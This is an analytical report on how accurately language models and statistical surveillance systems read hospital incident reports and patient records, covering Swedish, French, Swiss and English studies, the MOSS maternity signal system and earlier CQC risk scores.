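The manufacturer's stated purpose can change whether the software counts as a device. Suppose a company sells the same language model to search tonight's notes for patients who may have had a double dose of a blood thinner, so that a doctor can check on them. The software would then be used for the benefit of individual patients and would probably be a device. The guidance is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a disputed case.

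The EU's AI Act, a separate law, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, and a list of other uses such as emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public health care. Counting incidents by type fits neither category. But the list also includes monitoring and evaluating employees' performance, so a hospital that used the software to rank its nurses by their errors could bring it under the high-risk rules.

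The drawback of light regulation is that no outside body checks the product's accuracy before sale. According to the MDCG, the risk of harm does not affect whether software qualifies as a medical device, so the damage a misleading count could do would not change the software's status. The hospital or regulator that buys the software has to test it, but many English trusts had trouble producing even basic figures on their imaging tools.

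### Competition for money and staff

Text monitoring needs some of the same people as clinical tools, including the data specialists, IT departments and data-protection staff who were the bottleneck in several of the imaging projects. It also needs experts to label reports and check results, as the pharmacists did in Västmanland. A large region can probably run both kinds of project, but a small hospital with one data specialist may have to choose between them.

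Panch and colleagues thought that supporting decisions across a health system was unlikely to cost much, though they called the initial cost of development and re-equipping the system considerable. Tamang and colleagues put more weight on upkeep. They advised having a business plan for maintaining the software, and thought a system was unlikely to get past the research stage if the organisation had little incentive to use it. A monthly report on medication errors may have only one reader, so there may be less pressure to maintain it than a note-writing tool, whose keen users would complain if it stopped working.

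In other respects, clinical AI and text monitoring are complementary. Staff will sometimes describe in incident reports a fracture that the software missed or a drug that an AI scribe invented, so text monitoring could help hospitals oversee their clinical AI. It could also sort reports for safety staff, giving them more time to investigate. The stronger claim, that health services should move money from clinical tools to text monitoring, would require comparing what each achieves for its cost, and neither Panch and colleagues nor the Swedish advocates do this.

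A national or regional body could reduce the competition by reading the reports centrally. One team could maintain the model for 50 hospitals, so a small hospital would not need its own specialist. The team would still have to check a sample from every hospital, because a model that is accurate across the group can be inaccurate for one hospital.

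## How accurately language models read incident reports and patient records

Language models usually correctly identify what happened in an incident report. They are less reliable at sorting events into fine categories, and they sometimes give causes that aren't in the report. In Region Västmanland, a model and pharmacists agreed 96% of the time on whether medication was involved, but only 77% of the time on the type of error. Such scores also depend on which experts decide the right answers, because experts often disagree.

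### The Västmanland study

Krifors's team used o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. They changed only the prompt, the written instructions given to the model with each report, and did not retrain the model. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* describes how the team developed the prompt.

When the team first gave the model examples of reports that staff had classified, it agreed with the human classifications only about half the time, because the hundreds of people who made them had been inconsistent. Explicit rules, taken from guidelines and from patterns in the data, raised agreement to about 75%, while a simpler prompt that relied on the model's own knowledge reached 67%. The team then added rules that experienced pharmacists used but had never written down. Agreement stayed at about 75%, although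 in several of the remaining disagreements the model had arguably followed the guidelines more closely than the person had.

Finally, the team added a second prompt, the "critic", for the model to review each classification and flag any it would classify differently. Pharmacists examined the flagged reports, and the team revised the main prompt to match the pharmacists' decisions. In the finished system, the model classifies each report three times and the critic reviews each attempt, which gives six answers. The researchers suggest accepting the result if at least five answers match, and asking a person to decide if they split 4–2 or 3–3.

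The article does not report how often the answers split, or whether they split when the model was wrong. It is therefore unclear how much checking the method would save, or how many errors it would miss.

For the final test, two hospital pharmacists independently classified 200 reports from January to March 2024. The model agreed with them in 192 reports (96%) on whether medication was involved, and in 153 on which of eight types of error had occurred. The improvement from 75% to 96% may not be entirely due to the prompt, because the early comparisons seem to have used older, less consistent classifications.

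The article gives no separate sensitivity and specificity, and it does not say how many of the 200 reports concerned medication. The two results together still allow a rough reconstruction. The model wrongly flagged five reports and missed three. In another 39, it agreed with the pharmacists that medication was involved but chose a different type of error. (This assumes that a report both sides called unrelated to medication counted as a match on type too.) Each possible number of medication reports then implies a different set of figures:

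| Medication reports among the 200 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Medication reports given the right type | False alarms per 13,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 96% | 96% | 50% | about 530 |
| 140 | 98% | 92% | 70% | about 1,020 |
| 180 | 98% | 75% | 77% | about 3,060 |

Sensitivity is high in every row, but specificity could be anywhere from excellent to poor. The last column again assumes that 780 of the region's 13,000 yearly reports concern medication. At worst, false alarms would outnumber real cases by almost four to one. Correcting the totals for misclassification would require knowing which row is right.

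The worst case may be too pessimistic. The article calls the 200 reports "medication error reports", which suggests that staff had already labelled them as such. If so, the reports that pharmacists rejected were borderline cases, and an ordinary report about a fall would be easier for the model to exclude. But such a sample would also omit medication incidents that staff had labelled as something else, and finding those is one of the main reasons to use the model.

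The study covered one region and did not measure any effect on care. Other Swedish regions are now helping to extend the method. Because it depends only on written instructions, they can reuse it with a newer model, but they would need to test it again.

### Two tests of weaker programs

A program can raise very few false alarms and still produce misleading counts. *Validation of a natural language processing algorithm using national reporting data* (Mertes, Morgand et al., 2024) describes the French ADVENTURE study of 9,559 reports that anaesthetists sent to the national health authority between 2009 and 2020. The study used a topic model, an older and much simpler technique than a large language model. It groups reports by words that tend to occur together, and experts then name each group.

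The researchers dropped reports with too little usable text, which left 7,799. They tested the program on two kinds of event, medication errors and difficult intubation (trouble placing a breathing tube), by comparing the groups it formed with the titles of the 6,748 reports that had them.

| | Difficult intubation | Medication error |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with a matching title | 1,109 | 1,328 |
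| Sensitivity | 70.9% | 43.2% |
| Specificity | 96.6% | 98.9% |
| Correctly flagged | about 786 | about 574 |
| False alarms | about 192 | about 60 |
| Total flagged | about 978 | about 634 |

Going by the titles, medication errors were more common than difficult intubation. The program counted fewer than half of the medication errors and ranked difficult intubation well ahead, and the article repeats that order in its list of the most frequent events. A health authority that used this list to set priorities would have put the top two in the wrong order.

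Mertes and colleagues suggest that the program missed so many medication errors because people describe them in more varied words than they use for a difficult intubation. The program also assigned each report to a single main topic, so a drug error during an epidural could be filed under epidurals. According to the abstract, the program "accurately categorized" 88% of reports, but that is only the share it put in a group with a recognisable meaning, whether or not it was the right group.

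The grouping did help experts notice a gap in the surgical safety checklist. One group contained reports of operations and injections on the wrong side of the body. The experts found from these reports that the checklist had caught such mistakes in cataract surgery before the first cut, but had often failed to prevent nerve blocks on the wrong side because anaesthetists gave the injection before the surgeon arrived to go through the checklist. A hospital could act on this finding without knowing how many wrong-side blocks there were.

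In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*, Denecke and Paula (2025) tested a language model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, which avoids sending sensitive reports to an outside company. They ran Google's Gemma-2 on a MacBook Air and gave it 10,063 reports from 2006 to 2023 from the Swiss national database CIRRNET. They asked it to name the event, its cause and any contributing factors.

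In a sample of 100 reports, the model named the event correctly in 90, the cause in 84 and the contributing factors in 72. (The abstract gives 92 for events.) With a sample this small, the true figure for contributing factors could plausibly be between 62% and 80%. One researcher judged the model's answers, and the other reviewed 20 of the 100. This method tends to favour the model, because a plausible answer is easy to accept if the checker has not first written down their own.

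### Finding what a manual search missed

Larger models do very well on some simple questions. In England and Wales, coroners must write a report when an inquest reveals a danger that could cause more deaths. In *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports*, Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to search 4,730 of these reports for suicides of people aged 18 or under. The model found 73. The Office for National Statistics had found 37 in an official review, but 11 of the 73 dated from before the period that review covered.

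Three psychiatrists then assessed the 73 reports, mixed with 73 that the model had rejected, without knowing which were which. Their final classifications matched the model's for 97% of the reports. The official reviewers had relied on the judiciary website's category labels, which most reports lack, so the model's main advantage was probably that it could read every report.

The test is weaker evidence of how many child suicides the model missed, because the psychiatrists saw only 73 of the 4,657 reports it rejected. If the model had wrongly rejected 1% of those reports, it would have missed about 47 child suicides, yet a sample of 73 would have had almost an even chance of containing none of them. The psychiatrists also did not check how the model sorted the coroners' concerns into 23 themes, such as poor communication between services. A health service would use those themes to decide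 what to change.

### Reading patient records

#### Grading discharge summaries

Clinicians at Salford Royal Hospital in England had spent four years grading samples of discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. They graded about 47 a month, taking more than eight minutes over each. Hudson and colleagues used 1,876 of these graded summaries to train and test Meta's Llama 4 Scout to predict whether a clinician would call a section "perfect". In the table below, sensitivity is the share of perfect sections that the model recognised, and specificity is the share of imperfect ones. The AUROC again runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for complete separation of the two groups.

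| Section of the summary | Rated perfect by clinicians | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions for the family doctor | 69.5% | 95.1% | 89.6% | 0.962 |
| Advice for patients and carers | 59.7% | 95.9% | 85.5% | 0.954 |
| Medication changes | 90.3% | 97.1% | 73.0% | 0.672 |

The model did well on the first two sections, but its figures for medication changes cannot all describe the same set of summaries. If 90.3% of the sections were perfect, a model with this sensitivity and specificity would be right about 95% of the time, but the article reports 85.4%. Its AUROC would also have to be at least 0.71. Accuracy of 85.4% would fit a test set in which only about half the sections were perfect, so the researchers may have calculated some figures on a different mix of summaries. If the 85.4% does apply to the real mix, the model was less accurate than calling every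 section perfect, which would have been right 90.3% of the time. Either way, a hospital should not yet rely on the model for medication changes, where a mistake could do the most harm.

The trained model graded 107,000 summaries in about 14 minutes. At the clinicians' pace, grading 1,000 a month would take more than 140 hours. Sample size matters because small samples vary more by chance. If 70% of sections are perfect, the result from a sample of 47 can easily be 13 percentage points too high or too low, while a sample of 1,000 will usually be within three points. An apparent drop in quality at the end of 2019 disappeared when the model graded 1,000 summaries a month, so managers who reacted to the original chart might have been responding to chance variation.

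Hudson and colleagues also show that the model's monthly results closely followed the clinicians' on the summaries the clinicians had graded. But they had trained the model on four-fifths of those summaries, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

#### Searching for safety events

Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, looked for mistakes with adrenaline in 300 ambulance records of children in cardiac arrest. The recommended dose is 0.01 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the researchers counted ten times that as a severe overdose. They counted a first dose as severely late if it came at least ten minutes after both the ambulance's arrival and the start of the cardiac arrest.

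The SAFE-AI tool divides the work between a language model and ordinary software. GPT-5.4 mini finds the child's weight, the doses and the times in the record. The software then applies fixed rules, checked by clinicians, to determine whether there was an overdose or a delay. The researchers compared this method with having the language model make the whole judgement. Two physicians had reviewed every record independently and settled their differences by discussion.

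| | SAFE-AI | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Overdoses found | 79% | 90% |
| Overdose alarms that were correct | 85% | 72% |
| Delays found | 98% | 98% |
| Delay alarms that were correct | 69% | 66% |

SAFE-AI raised fewer false alarms about overdoses than the language model alone, but it missed about twice as many real overdoses. If a person will check every alarm anyway, the language model alone might be the better choice for detecting overdoses. But SAFE-AI lets a reviewer trace each result to a weight, a dose and a rule.

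These figures may be unreliable because the article contradicts itself. Its abstract gives an accuracy of 97.9% for overdoses and 91.6% for delays, but its results table gives 85% and 94%. Its statistical comparison also finds no difference between SAFE-AI and another version, although the same table gives that version clearly lower scores. Another team should repeat the test before a hospital relies on the tool. The tool would also need new rules for every other kind of safety event.

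#### Filling in stroke audits

Many hospitals send details of their stroke patients to a registry that compares quality of care, and clinicians have to copy these details from long discharge summaries. Lanz, Datseris and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, tried to automate this with 1,596 summaries, nearly all in Bulgarian, Greek, English, Polish or Romanian. Clinicians had already marked the relevant passages and answers. A small model finds the passage relevant to a question on the registry's form, and a larger model uses it to answer the question.

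The system gave the right answer 88% of the time, but nearly two-thirds of the questions had no supporting passage in the summary. Their answers were often default values, and the system got 95% of them right. Accuracy was 77% for questions that the text did answer, and it varied a great deal by language:

| Language | Correct, where the summary contained the answer |
|---|---|
| Greek | 88% |
| Bulgarian | 85% |
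| Romanian | 76% |
| English | 72% |
| Polish | 64% |

The system's main difficulty was finding the right passage. When the researchers supplied it, accuracy on these questions rose to 94%. The system shows the passage it used, so a clinician can check an answer without rereading the whole summary. Early measurements suggest that this saves about a quarter of the work. Full automation would save much more but is less realistic at this level of accuracy.

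### Errors that recur

Most of the eight disagreements in Västmanland came from ambiguous reports. In one, a technical fault had created a risk of a later medication error, and both answers were reasonable. In other disagreements, the model clearly misread the report. It did not count the disinfectant chlorhexidine as a medication, and it mistook the name of a sales catalogue for a drug.

Staff write for colleagues who know the local abbreviations and units. The Swiss reports are full of abbreviations, and Denecke and Paula did not check in detail whether the model understood them. In the stroke study, Bulgarian hospitals gave cholesterol in millimoles per litre, while most other hospitals used milligrams per decilitre, which gives a number about 39 times as large. The registry's unit was millimoles per litre, but only 46% of the Polish annotators converted the figure, so the reference answers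 were inconsistent. English summaries gave a date of birth instead of an age, so the system had to calculate the age.

Lanz and colleagues argue that errors in a registry do little damage because random ones tend to cancel out, but errors caused by a hospital's choice of units are not random. Their system was also much worse at finding passages in a language when they had not trained it on summaries in that language. They attribute the differences between languages mostly to how hospitals write their reports, so the system could also do worse on reports from a hospital that writes them unusually, even in a language it was trained on.

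Some evidence suggests that a model can work across hospitals. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) describes models trained on reports from one radiotherapy department and from a collection covering more than 50 centres. The models identified severe incidents about as well as people did, but the test used a curated set of reports, which may be tidier than those staff write when busy.

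Accuracy tends to fall as categories become narrower, partly because one event can fit several of them. If a doctor prescribes the wrong dose and a nurse gives it without noticing, the error could count as prescribing or as administration. The problem is much larger in American reports on faulty medical devices, where manufacturers must choose from 487 codes. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* notes that the code can depend on who assigns it. Managers may get more reliable counts by using five broad categories instead of fifty narrow ones.

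**Invented causes.** In one Swiss report, a patient received the wrong opioid painkiller. The report mentioned monitoring the patient, apparently as something staff did afterwards. Denecke and Paula found that the model had listed "inadequate patient monitoring" as a contributing factor, along with the lack of a double-check system, which the report did not mention. In nine of the 100 reports they checked, the model listed contributing factors even though the text described none and the prompt told it to use only information from the text.

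Inventions like these add up in a total because a model tends to fall back on the same familiar explanations. Denecke and Paula name missing double-checks as a recurring theme in the Swiss reports. The model may have invented some of them, and a manager who saw only the totals could not tell.

Larger models also invent details. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models could explain 19 published radiotherapy incidents. Medical physicists found unsupported or inaccurate content in 11% of the analyses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 61% of those by OpenAI's o3, and around 30% of those by each of the other two models. Most of these errors were minor. But one of the 19 cases was a routine alert in which nothing had gone wrong, and three of the four models still gave causes for it.

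### When the experts disagree

A model's score is only as good as the answers it is compared with. If the experts' answers are wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect model would score 95%, and a model that scored higher would be copying some of their mistakes. Several of the studies measured how often experts agreed with each other:

| Task | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| Answering stroke audit questions (Lanz and colleagues) | Two clinicians gave the same answer to 92% of the questions that both answered |
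| Identifying child suicides (Osian and colleagues) | Three psychiatrists agreed at first on 119 of 146 reports (82%) |
| Spotting invented content (Wang and colleagues) | Two physicists agreed on 79% of analyses |
| Rating the quality of an analysis from 1 to 5 (Wang and colleagues) | Two physicists gave the same score 43–51% of the time |

Even the 92% is probably too high, because it leaves out another 139 questions whose relevance the two clinicians disagreed about. In the study of ambulance records, the most common problem was disagreement between the physicians, which affected 28 of the 300 records. The model failed to extract the right information in 22.

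The articles on the Västmanland and Salford studies do not report how often their experts agreed with each other. The Västmanland article says that its model performed at "expert level", but supporting this claim would require comparing the model's 96% with how often one pharmacist agrees with another. More than 20 people did the grading at Salford, and Hudson and colleagues suggest that differences between them may partly explain the poor results for medication changes.

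The reference answers used to score models can also be incomplete. About 70% of the causes that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave for the radiotherapy incidents matched the published expert analyses, but the physicists judged 92% to be correct, so the published analyses had probably left out some valid causes. The titles used in the French study are an even cruder standard, because a title usually covers only one problem.

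Discussion can produce better answers than one person working alone, and the psychiatrists used it to resolve all 27 of their initial disagreements. But it takes more of the experts' time, which is one reason most of these test sets contain only a few hundred documents.

### Results from models since superseded

Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies. The French topic model is the most outdated, and its 43% sensitivity for medication errors is almost no guide to what a language model could do with the same reports. Gemma-2, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and all four models in the radiotherapy study have successors. GPT-5.4 mini, used in the ambulance study, is more recent, but it is a small model.

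*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same task, which gives some idea of how much the choice of model matters. Minnesota requires hospitals to report 29 kinds of serious event, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. A language model wrote 5,074 fictional incident reports, using details from real Japanese ones, and each of the 15 models was asked whether the hospital had to report the event. Some reports left out a crucial fact, which the model could request. For others, the rules were unclear, and the right answer was "uncertain".

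| Model | Complete reports | Rules unclear | Missing a crucial fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 65.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 66.5% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 7.8% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.7% | 26.8% | 79.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (70B), a medical model | 72.9% | 2.3% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a small model | 57.5% | 29.2% | 43.8% |

Small models did badly even on complete reports. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, is about the same size and age as the model in the Swiss study, so a hospital with better hardware could probably improve on the Swiss results by using a larger model. Medical training didn't help, and the three medical models were among the worst of the 15.

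The leading models have improved mostly at recognising uncertainty. GPT-5 was already almost as accurate as GPT-5.5 on complete reports, but when the rules were unclear, it recommended reporting the event in 72% of cases, compared with 32% for GPT-5.5. These errors all raise the count of reported events, so switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 would lower it.

These scores are probably higher than the same models would get on real reports, which contain more misspellings, abbreviations and gaps. Still, two patient-safety experts who reviewed 90 of the fictional reports rated them as realistic and agreed with the intended answer in 87. The test covers only whether a hospital must report an event, so it does not show whether newer models have stopped inventing causes, which was the most serious fault in the Swiss and radiotherapy studies.

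## Monitoring systems in use by regulators and health services

Very little public evidence shows that text monitoring has changed what a regulator or health service does. The Swedish regions that want to jointly sort incident reports are still working out how to share data and where to run the software. English maternity units now get automatic safety warnings, but these are based on counts of deaths rather than text. England's health regulator once used risk scores to choose which hospitals to inspect, but the scores were no better than chance at identifying hospitals with poor care.

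### Sweden's joint project on incident reports

Västmanland, Västra Götaland and Skåne started a project in December 2025 to extend the sorting of incident reports beyond Västmanland. Kjellberg and Lundin Lindegren, in *Från fritext till patientsäkerhet* ("From free text to patient safety", June 2026), explain that the regions want to produce a shared blueprint for data handling that Sweden's other regions could follow, rather than a finished tool.

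The project has six parts. One describes the systems in which each region stores its reports, and another compares the regions' computers and language models. A third covers how to work with companies and universities, including whether to buy or build software. The fourth is a clinical pilot, in which the regions plan to create a shared analysis tool and test it locally. The remaining two are communication and project management. The June report covers the computing part and gives no results from the pilot.

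Sharing the reports is harder than AI Sweden suggested in February 2026, when it stressed that completed reports are public records. Kjellberg and Lundin Lindegren write that the free text can identify patients and staff, that a region needs a legal basis for reusing it in AI, and that passing original reports between regions is legally complex. Both accounts can be right, because a citizen's right to request a document does not automatically allow a region to send thousands of them to another region.

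They propose two ways around the problem. The regions could generate artificial reports that keep the statistical patterns of the real ones without describing any actual patient. Such reports can still reveal parts of the originals, so the regions would first have to test them for leaks. Alternatively, the regions could use federated learning, in which each region trains a model on its own reports and shares only the model's numerical settings.

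These methods help the regions build a model together, but they do less for national comparisons, which are one of the main reasons for sharing. For example, nobody can count real medication errors in artificial reports. Each region could run the same model and publish only its totals, which would probably raise fewer legal problems, but the regions would then have to show that the model was equally accurate everywhere.

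The region of Västra Götaland runs language models on its own servers, Skåne relies mainly on cloud services, and Västmanland has only test environments so far. Västmanland's main obstacles are a lack of in-house skills and the cost of building and running the system.

Kjellberg and Lundin Lindegren recommend using open models, which a region can run on its own machines, for routine work and reserving commercial models such as GPT-5 for development and comparison. Västmanland's published accuracy figures came from a commercial OpenAI model, so the regions will have to measure accuracy again with whichever open model they choose.

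Sweden does not seem unusually slow. *System-wide analysis of qualitative hospital incident data* (Engstrom, Kenny and colleagues, 2024) used older text-analysis software on 1,245 incident descriptions from a network of Australian hospitals. It found the analysis feasible, but noted that health services have little experience of analysing such text on a large scale.

### England's AI warning system and its maternity signals

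In June 2025 the British government announced an AI system that would scan NHS data for safety problems. The government's *World-first AI system to warn of NHS patient safety concerns* says the system could search hospital databases for patterns of abuse, serious injury and death. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, would then send specialist inspectors.

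Meghana Pandit, one of the NHS's national medical directors, said the system would analyse routine hospital data and reports that staff submit from community services. Such reports usually contain free text, but the announcement does not specify whether the software would read that text or use only the coded fields. There appears to have been no announcement since that this wider system is in use.

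NHS England has launched the Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS), which the government had presented as the first step. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) announced its introduction across all maternity services in December 2025. The idea came from an investigation into failures in East Kent's maternity units. MOSS uses no free text, and its conventional statistical method needs no machine learning.

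MOSS counts stillbirths and deaths in the first 28 days among babies born at term. NHS England chose these deaths because poor care during labour causes them more often than it causes deaths among premature babies. The figures come from a national database of NHS patients that updates almost immediately, so hospitals did not have to collect new data. The government's announcement had also promised warnings about brain injuries, but NHS England left those for a later update.

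The method is a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the difference between actual and expected deaths. NHS England calculates the expected number from the national death rate and the number of births at each hospital site. Suppose the expected number at one site is six a year, or 0.5 a month. In a simplified version of the chart, a month without a death lowers the total by 0.5, and a month with two deaths raises it by 1.5. If seven babies die in six months when three deaths were expected, the total rises by 4.

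MOSS sends an amber signal when the total crosses a threshold and a red signal when it crosses a higher one. NHS England sets both thresholds to detect a death rate at least double the national rate, so a unit where deaths rose by half could go a long time without a signal.

#### What MOSS has found

NHS England reports that MOSS would have signalled at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham before the serious incidents there. That is encouraging, but the announcement does not include how early the signals would have come or how many other units would also have signalled. Without the number of other units, the result does not show whether MOSS can distinguish units with serious problems from the rest.

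NHS England promised in April 2026 to publish findings from MOSS every six months (*NHS overhauls clinical standards to reduce maternal deaths*). No findings appear to be public yet, so outsiders can't tell how many units have triggered a signal, how many of them had a real problem, or what they changed.

The main account of changed behaviour comes from Cathy Bevens, a midwife who leads on safety at Cambridge University Hospitals, a pilot site. She said the process had encouraged senior leaders to come and talk to staff and patients about their concerns. NHS England hoped for this kind of effect, but this is one person's account, in a press release promoting the system, and it does not show that care became safer.

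East Kent is an obvious place to look for stronger evidence. An independent review found that eight babies stillborn there between June 2025 and March 2026 might have survived with better care, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS admits 'failing families' over stillbirths* (2026), which summarises a BBC report. There were seven more stillbirths after the review, and the trust has ordered an investigation into those too.

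MOSS came into use partway through the first period, but the summary does not mention whether it signalled. MOSS may not have counted all the deaths, because they include any stillbirth after 34 weeks and MOSS covers only babies born at term, normally 37 weeks or later.

The reviewers at East Kent found weaknesses in the care of high-risk pregnancies, in triage, in spotting poor growth and in the use of interpreters. No one could have identified these from a count of deaths, but they might have shown up in patient notes and incident reports, which is a reason to monitor text alongside a system like MOSS.

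### The regulator's earlier risk scores

The CQC has already tried to use data to decide which hospitals to inspect. From 2013 it gave each NHS trust a risk score based on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, surveys and reports from whistle-blowers. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for a risk and 2 for an elevated risk. The CQC added up the scores and expressed the total as a percentage of the worst possible score.

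For example, a trust with 150 indicators could score at most 300 points. If nine of them showed a risk and six an elevated risk, it would score 21 points, or 7% of the maximum, just enough to put it in the first of six bands, where risk was highest.

In *Intelligent Monitoring?*, Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016) compared the scores with the results of 103 later inspections. Inspectors rated each trust Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate. The table counts the two lowest ratings as poor.

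| Risk band before the inspection | Inspections | Poor rating | Inadequate rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands 1–3 (higher risk) | 50 | 39 (78%) | – |
| Bands 4–6 (lower risk) | 53 | 43 (81%) | – |
| Band 1 only | 27 | – | 6 (22%) |
| Bands 2–6 | 76 | – | 7 (9%) |

Trusts in the lower-risk bands were slightly more likely to get a poor rating than those in the higher-risk bands. The prediction was right in 49 of the 103 cases (47.6%). Someone who predicted a poor rating for every trust would have been right 82 times.

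The scores did somewhat better at finding the worst trusts. If the CQC had carried out only the 27 inspections in the top band, it would have found 6 of the 13 Inadequate ratings, whereas 27 inspections chosen at random would have found 3 or 4. But this difference could be due to chance, and it came from the most favourable cut-off the researchers tried.

Griffiths and colleagues could not determine why the scores failed. The CQC gave every indicator the same weight, so the rest may have obscured the useful ones. Most of the data also described whole trusts. In UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, Henry Rothstein, one of the researchers, gives the example of a hospital that would get a single score despite having world-class stroke care and poor maternity care.

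The problem may also have been with the ratings, since inspectors can be inconsistent or may notice things that no indicator measures. The CQC could also have brought forward some inspections because of other information, which might have made the scores look better or worse than they were.

The study led the regulator to change its practice. According to UKRI, which funds British research, the CQC examined which indicators were most closely related to its ratings, then replaced the system with a new one. UKRI gives no figures on whether the new system predicts those ratings any better.

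These results are a reason for caution about text monitoring, but they don't test it directly, because the CQC's scores turned surveys and whistle-blowers' reports into numbers without using software to analyse what people had written. A count of medication errors from incident reports could fail in the same way if the CQC added it to its 150 indicators, especially since more reports can be a sign that a hospital is more open about errors.

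The failure of the CQC's scores gives little reason to expect MOSS to fail. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) separates three tasks: rating organisations, choosing which to inspect, and continuous surveillance for new problems. The CQC's scores were for choosing inspections, whereas MOSS is for surveillance. MOSS also follows a few closely related outcomes at each site, so it does not average a bad maternity unit with a good stroke unit.

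### What patients write online

In one study, patients' online comments predicted inspection outcomes better than the CQC's indicators did. For *Predicting inspection outcomes using ‘patient voice’*, Griffiths and Leaver collected more than 1.5 million tweets, Facebook posts and comments on feedback websites about NHS hospitals. One program picked out comments about the quality of care, and another scored how positive or negative they were. The researchers then calculated a moving average of the scores for each hospital.

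The study compared each hospital's average on the day an inspection began with the rating that followed, and reported a strong, statistically significant relationship for both single hospitals and whole trusts. Using comments from before the inspection was important because a bad rating can itself lead to angry posts.

This is the most direct evidence in favour of regulators reading text, but a statistical relationship does not show how many failing hospitals the method would catch, or how many good ones it would flag. The comments and the ratings might also have had a common cause. If a scandal had already made a hospital notorious, patients would probably complain more and inspectors would arrive expecting trouble. In that case, the CQC would have learned little from the comments.

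Griffiths and Leaver report that their program sorted tweets with 95.9% accuracy into four aspects of care quality or none. That sounds better than it may be, because most tweets that mention hospitals concern things like recruitment and publicity, so calling every tweet irrelevant could also give a fairly high score. (One in 1,500 was about cake.)

The researchers had no power to start an inspection, so they could not test whether acting on a fall in a hospital's average would prevent harm. They published the work in 2017 in the summary and a journal article, *Wisdom of patients*. Patients' use of these websites has probably changed since then, so a regulator would need to repeat the comparison before relying on it.

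### From a signal to action

NHS England has set out in detail who must respond to a MOSS signal, which is at least as important as the statistics. A signal triggers an email to everyone registered for the hospital site. The unit's leaders, including its heads of midwifery and obstetrics, then have eight working days to work with labour ward staff to check that the ward is safe. A senior trust executive must approve the result.

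A red signal also requires a review by someone from outside the trust. Executives must report any safety problem at the next public board meeting. Serious or unresolved problems go to regional officials and then to a national group that meets every six weeks. Text monitoring projects seldom have rules like these. The Swedish regions plan to look for patterns of risk in their reports, but their June report sets no deadline for acting on those patterns.

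#### False alarms

NHS England says an amber signal means there is a 95% chance that the increase in deaths is real. That is probably too optimistic, because 95% confidence usually means that a unit with no underlying increase still has a 5% chance of triggering a signal. As with sepsis alerts, the share of signals that are real depends on how common real increases are.

Suppose England had 150 units and the death rate had truly doubled at five of them. If MOSS gave an amber signal at four of those five within a year, and at 5% of the other 145 by chance, there would be four real amber signals and about seven false ones, so just over a third would be real. If it gave a red signal at three of the five, and at 1% of the other 145 by chance, about two-thirds of the red signals would be real.

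A real increase may also have causes other than poor care. Units at hospitals that operate on newborn babies' hearts may trigger signals more often because they care for more babies with severe heart defects. NHS England's *Annex 5*, a list of questions and answers about MOSS, explains that the system does not adjust for this, or for patients' ethnicity or poverty. Such adjustments could hide genuine problems, and the data are not detailed enough to make them well.

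NHS England compares MOSS to a smoke alarm. Accepting some false alarms is reasonable when each takes up a few days of managers' time and missing a real problem could lead to deaths. MOSS would be a poor way to rank hospitals, and NHS England tells users not to use it to manage performance.

Text monitoring could produce many more false alarms, because text can describe so many kinds of problem. If a regulator watched 200 trusts for 50 types of incident, and each type had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each trust in any month, it would get about 100 false alarms a month. It would have to set much higher thresholds, combine signals or ignore most of the alarms.

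#### Who investigates

MOSS relies on the unit to investigate itself first. This is quick and uses no inspectors, but the managers who investigate may be the ones who overlooked the problem. At East Kent, reviewers found weaknesses in how staff escalated concerns and how the organisation learned from mistakes. An amber signal at such a unit might lead to little more than a completed form, because only a red signal brings in an outside reviewer.

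The government's wider AI system would depend on the CQC, which has limited capacity. In 2016 Griffiths and colleagues reported that it had about 1,400 inspectors for 49,528 locations, or one for every 35. More recently, the UK government's *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* examined 980 assessments made under a newer approach. On average, inspectors considered 9.2 of the 34 statements that define good care, and fewer than half of the statements on safety.

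Text could help by showing inspectors where to look. With only a high risk score, an inspector has to look at everything, but if several reports describe the same faulty handover between two wards, the inspector can go straight to those wards.

Health services may not fix a problem even when it has been correctly identified. English maternity services already have plenty of advice. Nuffield Trust's *Is England making progress to improve maternity care?* notes that NHS England has compiled 748 recommendations from a decade of maternity inquiries and policies.

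### The same barriers again

The Swedish project has run into most of the difficulties that delayed imaging AI. MOSS avoided many of them by using data that NHS England already had.

| Barrier | Swedish incident reports | MOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Sharing original reports between regions is legally complex | Uses national data that NHS England already receives |
| Integration | Three regions with different systems and computing arrangements | Staff register for one online system |
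| Ownership | No decision on who would run and pay for shared computers | NHS England runs it, and named people must respond |
| Cost and skills | Main obstacles in Västmanland | No new data collection, and no statistical training for users |

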